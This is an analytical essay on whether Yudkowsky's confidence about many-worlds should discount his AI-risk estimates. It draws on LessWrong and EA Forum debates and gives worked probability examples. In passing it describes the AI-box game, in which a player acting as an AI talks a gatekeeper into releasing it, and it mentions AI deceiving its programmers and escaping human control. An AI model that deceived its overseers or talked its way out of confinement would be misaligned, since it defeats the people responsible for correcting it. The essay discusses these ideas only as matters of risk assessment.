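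For contrast, he described how scientists had dealt with the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth. They listed what they didn't know and then went to find out:

- They built telescopes to discover the orbits of asteroids that cross the Earth's path.
- They sent out probes and collected meteorites to learn what asteroids are made of.
- They fired projectiles at high speed to see how much damage an impact would do.
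- They crashed a probe into a comet and planned other ways to change an object's course.

(In 2022, NASA shifted the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.) Friedenbach wanted AI researchers to do similar research. He suggested finding out how AI systems build their models of the world, how their designers specify goals, and when people can safely keep an AI confined.

This is good advice, but the comparison with asteroids has limits. Craters show how often large asteroids have hit the Earth, and the same physical laws apply to small rocks and big ones. There are no past superintelligences to count, and a test on a weak AI may not predict how a much stronger one will behave. A commenter also noticed that Friedenbach was himself arguing from an analogy, since he assumed that what worked for asteroids would work for AI. The commenter supported experiments when they are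 possible, but said that nobody can run a randomised trial on universes with and without a Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who insist on experiments may also end up studying whatever is easiest to test.

Friedenbach's stricter rule was that a thought experiment should only send people to look for data, never change their beliefs. One of his critics asked how probable it is that 3,339,799 is a prime number. Someone who has never thought about it might say 50 per cent. But only about one number in fifteen of that size is prime, which lowers the estimate to 7 per cent. The number ends in 9, so it isn't divisible by 2 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 17 per cent. Its digits add up to 43, so it isn't divisible by 3 either, which raises it to about 25 per cent. Each change was reasonable, though nobody ran an experiment. Friedenbach replied that mathematics is special, and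 that questions about the world need evidence from outside our heads.

He was right that pure thought can't tell anyone what an AI will do. But thinking can show what the existing evidence implies, which people often haven't worked out. Still, a more sympathetic commenter on *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* agreed with him about the danger and said that people in the community, himself included, changed their minds too much in response to clever arguments.

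The experiments available in 2015 were poor. Yudkowsky had invented a game in which one player pretends to be an AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out of its box, and some gatekeepers did. Defenders said this refuted the idea that nobody could ever talk their way out. Friedenbach thought it tested only how two people behave under arbitrary rules. Another critic objected that the gatekeeper had to keep talking and that the players kept the transcripts secret. The game does counter the claim that escape is impossible, but it can't show how likely a real AI would be to escape.

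By 2026, tests of AI agents and incidents involving them had become part of the case for risk. So Friedenbach's charge applies more to how Yudkowsky first reached his conclusion than to the evidence people can now use to judge it.

### When the answer can't wait

In a reply to Friedenbach, Bensinger said the Sequences used many-worlds because it is so hard to test. He added that Yudkowsky had not meant it as a typical scientific question or as permission to ignore evidence. With cryonics or the risk of extinction, people have to act on their best guess long before scientists have a definite answer. They should still look for evidence, but even someone deciding which studies to pay for has to judge which untested ideas are promising. The astronomers who wanted telescopes to search for asteroids had to make that kind of judgment too.

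Friedenbach's own plans support Bensinger. He preferred cryonics to a rival method that would preserve the information in a brain but destroy the brain itself. He could think of no experiment to show whether a person would survive as information alone, so he chose the method that might work either way and thought it wrong to promote the other. He based a life-and-death decision on a possibility he could neither test nor rule out, and people who worry about AI reason in much the same way.

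He also believed that advanced AI could help end much human suffering within a generation, and he accused the LessWrong community of standing in the way. That forecast went as far beyond the evidence as Yudkowsky's, so somebody who distrusts all such reasoning has to reject both.

Friedenbach advised people who can't test a question to act as if they don't know the answer. This is sensible, but not knowing is different from giving the danger a probability of zero. Suppose someone finds a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 25 per cent chance equally plausible. For a decision they have to make today, the chance is the average of the two, 13 per cent. Their uncertainty is also a good reason to look for more information.

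### How alike are the two arguments?

Yudkowsky's arguments about many-worlds and AI both reach conclusions that experiments haven't settled. They extend what people know about familiar cases to cases that nobody has observed, from atoms to whole laboratories and from human minds to much more capable machines. Both arguments can also fail if they leave out the correct possibility. QBists don't think the wave function is a thing that could branch, and future AI systems may work in ways that neither Yudkowsky nor his critics considered.

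The premises are very different, however. The case for many-worlds starts from the Schrödinger equation, and nothing so precise or well tested exists for AI. The usual argument is roughly that:

1. people will build AI systems much more capable than themselves;
2. a system can be very capable without having goals that are good for people;
3. developers won't learn in time how to give such systems good goals reliably;
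4. people won't be able to stop a system that has bad ones.

These are claims about engineering, institutions and behaviour. They don't rely on the simplicity prior, so its problems as a guide to quantum mechanics don't carry over. A critic in the discussion of Friedenbach's post suspected that the prior comes in earlier, because people who study ideal reasoners such as Solomonoff induction start to picture a real AI as almost all-knowing. A defender replied that the fear that an AI might deceive its programmers didn't come from staring at an equation. That is probably true, but the critic had a point, because Yudkowsky's line about the apple did use Solomonoff induction to suggest how much a superintelligence could learn from very little.

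He had acknowledged in *The Dilemma* that fields such as economics may not allow the exact comparison of hypotheses he made in physics, and forecasting AI is much more like economics. A reader who accepts every step of the argument for many-worlds has therefore learned very little about how to estimate the probability of any of the four claims about AI.

The conclusions also need different amounts of confidence. Yudkowsky said that many-worlds wins outright, which is a claim of near certainty. Someone who gives each of the four claims about AI a probability of 60 per cent, assuming that the earlier ones are true, gets a 13 per cent chance of disaster by this route. That is too low to say that a theory of physics has won, but most people would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing.

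A simple formula shows when a precaution is worth taking. Let *p* be the probability of disaster, *r* the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* the loss if disaster happens, and *C* the cost of the precaution. It is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the loss is 10,000 times the cost of a precaution that removes 1 per cent of the risk. If *p* is 13 per cent, the precaution is worth 13 times its cost. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, it is worth a tenth of its cost. So acting on the argument requires a substantial probability, though not certainty, unless one is willing to let a large enough *L* justify almost anything.

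Friedenbach's best point is about *r*. He said nobody could tell how much the work at Yudkowsky's institute reduced the risk, if at all. A precaution that delays useful medicine, or sends researchers after the wrong problem, could do more harm than good. A high probability of disaster doesn't help anyone choose between precautions if they don't know which ones work, and thought experiments are least helpful for finding that out.

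The physics example therefore gives the case for AI risk no real support. At most it shows that a careful amateur can reach a defensible position on a hard question before the experts agree, which doesn't make any of the four claims about AI more probable. The example doesn't weaken the case much either. If physicists discovered that collapse is real, that would be no new reason to think AI developers can control what they build.

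The example does count against being nearly certain that AI will cause a disaster. Even with a precise equation and undisputed data, Yudkowsky's argument for many-worlds left out serious rival interpretations and couldn't justify his confidence. For a disaster to be 99 per cent likely by the route above, the four claims would each have to be more than 99.7 per cent likely on average, and none of them is as well supported as the Schrödinger equation.

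## Does his confidence about many-worlds count against his judgement of AI risk?

Yudkowsky's arguments about many-worlds and AI share almost no premises. But most people who hear his warnings about AI can't check every step, so they have to decide how far to trust his judgement. According to the track-record argument, they should discount his near-certainty about AI because he also claimed near-certainty about many-worlds, on evidence that didn't justify it. He has little basis for objecting to this procedure, because he once recommended a very similar one.

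### Sorting the contrarians

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (December 2009), Yudkowsky guessed that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, because some people like unpopular views in general. He had no experiment to cite for this. Among these contrarians, he expected to find a smaller group who disagree with the majority for good reasons and are usually right.

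To find them, he proposed asking ten thousand educated people about a long list of contrarian views and seeing which views go together. The pollster would need a few questions with known answers to tell which cluster is the correct one. Yudkowsky could think of only three "slam-dunks": atheism is true, many-worlds is true, and philosophers' zombies (imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness) are impossible. If people who gave these answers were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would take a closer look at it. He also suggested asking a thousand economists about many-worlds and checking whether its firm supporters made different economic forecasts.

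Yudkowsky did not want this to replace looking at people's arguments. "Meta should be spice, not meat," he wrote. He also noticed that his three questions had more in common with one another than with a subject like nutrition.

A college professor objected in the comments that it would be irrational for him to treat many-worlds as a slam-dunk, since physicists disagree and he would never understand the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a slam-dunk "in reality, not in the mind". He said the poll questions only needed to have true answers, and that people taking the poll could get the right answer by trusting the right physicists.

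That is logical, but it makes the test useless to anyone who doesn't already know whether many-worlds is true. About six in seven of the researchers in Nature's 2025 survey would fail it. Another commenter, who had spent years studying the interpretations, had met dogmatic supporters of many-worlds before, but he found Yudkowsky exceptional in wanting to make it a test of rationality in general.

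Other commenters doubted that the poll would find a cluster of people who are usually right. If many people copy their opinions from one writer who is right about three things and wrong about two, all five opinions will be correlated. Eric Falkenstein, who writes about financial risk, is also an awkward example in the essay. Yudkowsky named him among the critics he noticed because they accused a field of ignoring its own data, but a later commenter reported that Falkenstein wrote in 2016 that he had become a Christian and did not believe in evolution by natural selection. One person can't refute a correlation, but Yudkowsky knew of no survey that had found such a correlation.

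*Is my view contrarian?* (2014) quotes a stricter rule from Robin Hanson. Contrarian views are less accurate on average, so outsiders should usually give them a lower probability than standard views. A contrarian who wants more credence should point to an outside sign that correlates with being right. Belief in many-worlds can't be that sign for an outsider with no opinion about quantum mechanics.

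### The critics turn it round

In August 2010 a LessWrong user called XiXiDu, who was donating to the Singularity Institute, asked whether he should believe its claims about AI. He worried that its arguments supported one another but had no foundation. One of his examples was many-worlds. He was willing to accept that it might be the only consistent interpretation without magic, but he thought such a conclusion was too weak to support further speculation. He also asked why well-known people who had thought about advanced AI, such as the writer Vernor Vinge, weren't using all their influence to warn everyone.

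Yudkowsky replied that the physics series would show XiXiDu that many-worlds was "nailed down with shocking solidity". In a later comment, Yudkowsky was exasperated that XiXiDu had picked many-worlds, "of all things, to accuse us of overconfidence". Both had chosen the example because they thought it obviously supported their own side.

The subject came up again in 2012, after Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Institute that May. He complained that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements and had poor grounds for believing in its own superior rationality. His case didn't depend on quantum mechanics, but when LessWrong readers discussed who was right, one cited the physics series in Yudkowsky's favour. This reader said that the community took Yudkowsky seriously on quantum mechanics although he was an amateur, so perhaps other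 amateurs had something useful to say about AI.

Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had only "found cogent things to repeat". This reader would have chosen many-worlds himself if he had to pick an interpretation, but he objected that Yudkowsky presented only one side of the dispute, and said he would trust Yudkowsky less on other subjects because of it. This is a better criticism than most, because it doesn't depend on whether many-worlds is true. Anyone can check whether a writer describes the rival views fairly, and Yudkowsky's series left out some serious ones.

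The critic who complained that year that Yudkowsky had never shown his proof to physicists was answering a request for a specific example of overconfidence. He quoted a remark that many-worlds is obviously true and "a proposition far simpler than the argument for supporting SIAI" (the Institute's initials at the time). Another commenter replied that physicists couldn't neatly debunk the argument because it was the kind of informal reasoning they use when they disagree about interpretations. That is a fair defence of the argument, but if experts take sides on a question for informal reasons, the answer is unlikely to be obvious.

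That remark's ranking of the two questions also supports the critics. If many-worlds is the easier question and Yudkowsky was too sure of his answer to it, he has even more reason to be careful about the harder one.

### Deferring to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post saying that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and that people should try to die with more dignity. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought this was wrong and could do harm if many people believed it. He also thought the post contained few arguments but had a large effect because readers trusted its author. In June he wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about how much they should trust Yudkowsky.

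Garfinkel accepted two reasons to give Yudkowsky's estimates extra weight. Yudkowsky had perhaps thought about AI risk longer than anyone else, and he had developed many of the original arguments. But Garfinkel also pointed to a series of dramatic predictions Yudkowsky had made about technology that had turned out wrong or at least seemed overconfident. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

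He described his examples as cherry-picked. After a long discussion, he also conceded that he had not done enough to show how the considerations balanced, and that he might drop one example. But he still thought the record suggested "a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".

A researcher who disagreed with Garfinkel said that breaking new ground leads to a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. The researcher thought deference was most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been very good at finding those ideas. Garfinkel replied that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. By 2022 the community already took AI risk seriously, and it needed to know whether the danger was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

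Many-worlds is a useful example because Yudkowsky did not invent it. He mainly contributed his explanation of it and his degree of certainty, so if he was overconfident, the risks of original work can't excuse it.

One commenter made the connection to AI explicitly. He thought Yudkowsky's understanding of physics was impressive for a layman, and accepted that many-worlds might well be correct. But he doubted that Yudkowsky had properly allowed for the lack of experimental evidence, the chance that physicists would replace quantum mechanics or find a better interpretation, or problems nobody had thought of. He saw a pattern of overconfident pronouncements, and thought people should take it into account when considering Yudkowsky's belief that the probability of an AI catastrophe was close to 1, though he called it only one small piece of evidence among many.

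### Is it as certain as the Earth going round the Sun?

The commenter's main example came from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Christiano had criticised Yudkowsky for comparing many-worlds to heliocentrism. Even if we were deeply wrong about physics, we could still be almost certain that the Earth goes round the Sun, because astronomers can observe the solar system directly. The case for many-worlds depends much more on the physics being right. Aaronson had made a similar objection ten years earlier.

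Rob Bensinger asked where Yudkowsky had made the comparison. He pointed out that someone can compare two claims without thinking them equally probable, just as one can call both homeopathy and a flat Earth silly. In *Many Worlds, One Best Guess*, Yudkowsky mentioned an Earth-centred universe to explain why people look for an exception to the Schrödinger equation, and he attached no probabilities to the remark. Christiano is right that one of the two claims is much more secure than the other, but the comparison alone doesn't prove that Yudkowsky missed this.

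The commenter then quoted stronger lines from the physics series. In one, Yudkowsky calls many-worlds "an obvious fact, if you have all your marbles lined up correctly". In another, he writes that the only question left is how long people will take to change their minds.

A reply that appears to be Christiano's defended even these. If an animal has been killing people in a town, someone who has seen photographs of a tiger and found what look like its tracks might say that it's obviously a tiger and get annoyed with neighbours who still blame a bear. They could do this while still allowing some chance that the photographs are a hoax. The reply called 99 per cent a defensible estimate for many-worlds, though its author would go somewhat lower. He thought Yudkowsky's real fault was misrepresenting people who disagreed with him and being obnoxious about it.

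This is a reasonable reading of the word "obvious", but the word is weak evidence of how confident Yudkowsky was. Someone might use it to mean 95 per cent confidence or 99.99999 per cent, and he never gave a number.

### Does a correct bold claim earn credit?

Another commenter, who called himself an extremist in favour of many-worlds, thought that the complaint about overconfidence was confused. In his example, most mathematicians believe that 5 + 5 = 10, but a large minority believe that it is 11. The person who says that it is 10 and that anyone who disagrees is totally wrong deserves the most credit, and the person who says 10 but recommends humility comes second. He concluded that Yudkowsky deserves more credit for being so sure if careful thought shows that many-worlds is correct, and should be criticised for being wrong if it doesn't.

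The usual way to score probabilities partly supports him. A forecaster pays a penalty, in bits, equal to the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability they gave to the truth. Someone who says 50 per cent pays one bit whatever happens. For many-worlds, the penalties would be:

| Stated probability of many-worlds | Penalty if it is true | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.74 bits | 1.3 bits |
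| 99% | 0.014 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 bits | 10 bits |
| 99.99999% | 0.00000014 bits | 23 bits |

If many-worlds is true, someone who gave it 99 per cent scores about 0.7 bits better than someone who gave it 60 per cent. Confidence above 99 per cent can improve the score very little. Going from 99.9 to 99.99999 per cent gains about 0.0014 bits if many-worlds is true and adds about 13 bits to the penalty if it is false. A forecaster who kept making this bet would have to be right about 9,200 times for every mistake to break even.

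The critic supposed that the evidence could justify only 99.9 per cent confidence in many-worlds, while Yudkowsky claimed 99.99999. Yudkowsky's average penalty would then be about 0.023 bits, compared with 0.011 for someone who stated the justified figure. The extra penalty is tiny on average because almost all of it comes in the one case in a thousand where many-worlds is false. Such a mistake might do little harm when it concerns a theory of physics, but the same habit could do great harm in someone who uses extreme probabilities to decide whether a plan is worth trying.

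Bensinger agreed that someone can be right and still overconfident. A person who gives heads a probability of 0.999999999 before tossing a coin is bad at reasoning, even if the coin lands heads. He accepted that a probability with a hundred nines would be too high for many-worlds, but did not think that Yudkowsky had been overconfident.

The defender also compared many-worlds with his own atheism. He was extremely confident that no God listens to prayers, although he had read almost no theology by people who disagree. So a person can sometimes be rightly certain without studying the other side. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because theologians often believed in God before they began studying theology, so their agreement is weak evidence to an outsider. Students rarely take up physics because they already believe in the Copenhagen interpretation, and the physicists who reject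 many-worlds include people who know the Schrödinger equation far better than Yudkowsky does.

### What a reader can infer

Experiments have not settled whether many-worlds is true, and may never do so, so we can't check whether Yudkowsky's claim is right. But we may still learn something about his judgement from how confident he is.

Suppose that an overconfident person would call many-worlds obvious with a probability of 80 per cent, whatever the evidence. A well-calibrated person would do so with a probability of 60 per cent if the evidence justified it, and 5 per cent if it didn't. Let *w* be the probability, in the reader's opinion, that the evidence does justify it. The chance that a calibrated person would call it obvious is then

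0.6 × *w* + 0.05 × (1 − *w*)

Dividing 0.8 by this figure gives the likelihood ratio in favour of "overconfident":

| Reader's probability that "obvious" is justified | Chance that a calibrated person says it | Likelihood ratio for "overconfident" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 32.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 54.5% | 1.5 |

A reader who shares Aaronson's doubts about gravity belongs near the top of the table and should count Yudkowsky's confidence as almost three bits of evidence that he is overconfident. Bensinger belongs near the bottom and should count it as only about half a bit. The two can agree completely about how to reason from a track record and still draw very different conclusions, because they disagree about the physics.

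Yudkowsky called many-worlds obvious in several essays, but they also count as only one piece of evidence, because they all repeat the same judgement. More evidence has to come from other subjects. Scott Alexander, who admires Yudkowsky, found him overconfident a lot of the time.

Yudkowsky's old prediction about nanotechnology is more relevant to AI than many-worlds is. It was also a forecast that a new technology would kill everyone, and it had a date, so we know it was wrong. He was very young when he made it, which is some excuse. But Garfinkel did not accept that it was like a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years working on the problem.

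Other evidence favours Yudkowsky's judgement. In a late exchange under the 2009 essay, one of his defenders pointed out that he had been right, as an amateur, to say that AI alignment was a big problem. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, now takes it seriously, and so do winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. This success is more relevant than any opinion about quantum mechanics. But it supports only his judgement that the problem deserved attention, which would be sound even if the risk were 5 per cent, and doesn't show that he is good at telling a 90 per cent risk from a 99 per cent one.

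### Zombies, and what opponents believe

In August 2023 a philosophy undergraduate and former fan published an essay arguing that Yudkowsky is frequently, confidently and egregiously wrong. Its main examples were zombies, decision theory and animal consciousness. Zombies are also one of the three slam-dunks from 2009.

Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky had written that the standard term for this position is "epiphenomenalism", the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. The undergraduate objected that this is the wrong term. A philosopher can accept the zombie argument and still believe that in our world consciousness affects what people do. The encyclopedia article that Yudkowsky had cited in support says so.

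Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never meant that these philosophers openly accept epiphenomenalism. He meant that they are confused about what their thought experiment shows, because a zombie by definition has everything that makes us talk about consciousness. That argument is serious and may be right, but it concerns what his opponents ought to conclude, and he had presented it as a description of what they believe.

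He also objected that the essay opened with personal attacks before supporting them. After answering its points about the brain's energy efficiency and about zombies, he told readers to expect the rest to be no better. He was asking them to judge the whole essay by its author's record on two points, which is the same sort of inference that the essay made about him.

The fairest reply came from a commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, who thought that Yudkowsky was far too confident on all three subjects but that none of the mistakes was egregious. A few serious philosophers have also denied that animals are conscious. A philosopher who reviewed a decision theory paper by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares for a journal thought it might be publishable after revision, which is rare for authors with no training in the field. Soares and a professional philosopher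 later published a paper on the same theory in a leading journal. Another commenter said that three examples from a long career can't show that someone is *frequently* wrong.

Still, in both the zombie dispute and the physics, Yudkowsky's own position is defensible but his account of the other side is poor. He took Copenhagen to claim that collapse is a physical event, although many of its supporters don't believe that, and he said that philosophers who accept the zombie argument hold a view that many of them reject. This fits the reply about the tiger, whose author thought the problem was how Yudkowsky reasons about people rather than about the physical world.

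If that is right, the discount should be larger for some parts of his case about AI than for others. His claim that a very capable system could have goals that are bad for people is about machines, while his claims that developers won't solve the problem in time and that nobody will stop a dangerous system depend partly on what other researchers understand and how they will respond. Someone who often misjudges what his opponents think could easily be too pessimistic about them. However, two examples are little evidence, and AI developers may still be as careless as he says.

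### Who needs to discount his estimate?

The inference matters most to a reader who relies entirely on Yudkowsky for their opinion. Suppose he tells them that a catastrophe is 99 per cent likely, and they think such claims come true 99 per cent of the time when a calibrated person makes them but only half the time when an overconfident person does. If they think he is equally likely to be either, their own estimate should be about 75 per cent. The many-worlds example then lowers it to 56 per cent if they think his certainty about physics was probably unjustified, or to 70 per cent if they think it was probably justified. These numbers are only illustrative, but even a large discount can leave someone who defers to him very worried.

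The many-worlds example should have much less effect on a reader who has studied the argument about AI risk. If Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that AI developers can't reliably control what they build, its strength doesn't depend on his views about physics. His record only affects how carefully the reader should check that reason for gaps, especially possibilities he left out.

Yudkowsky's record can also matter less when other people agree with him. Shortly before Garfinkel's post appeared, Christiano published a list of points about AI on which he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. Christiano was willing to criticise Yudkowsky, so his agreement on a particular point is useful evidence, and Yudkowsky's mistakes about physics don't weaken it.

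But agreement is weaker evidence when people get their opinions from one another. Garfinkel thought that many people's views on AI came partly from Yudkowsky, even when they didn't realise it. If ten researchers expect a catastrophe because they trust him, their estimates add almost nothing to his, and we should discount them as much as his. Ten people who worked through the problem separately would provide much better evidence, even if they all first heard about it from him.
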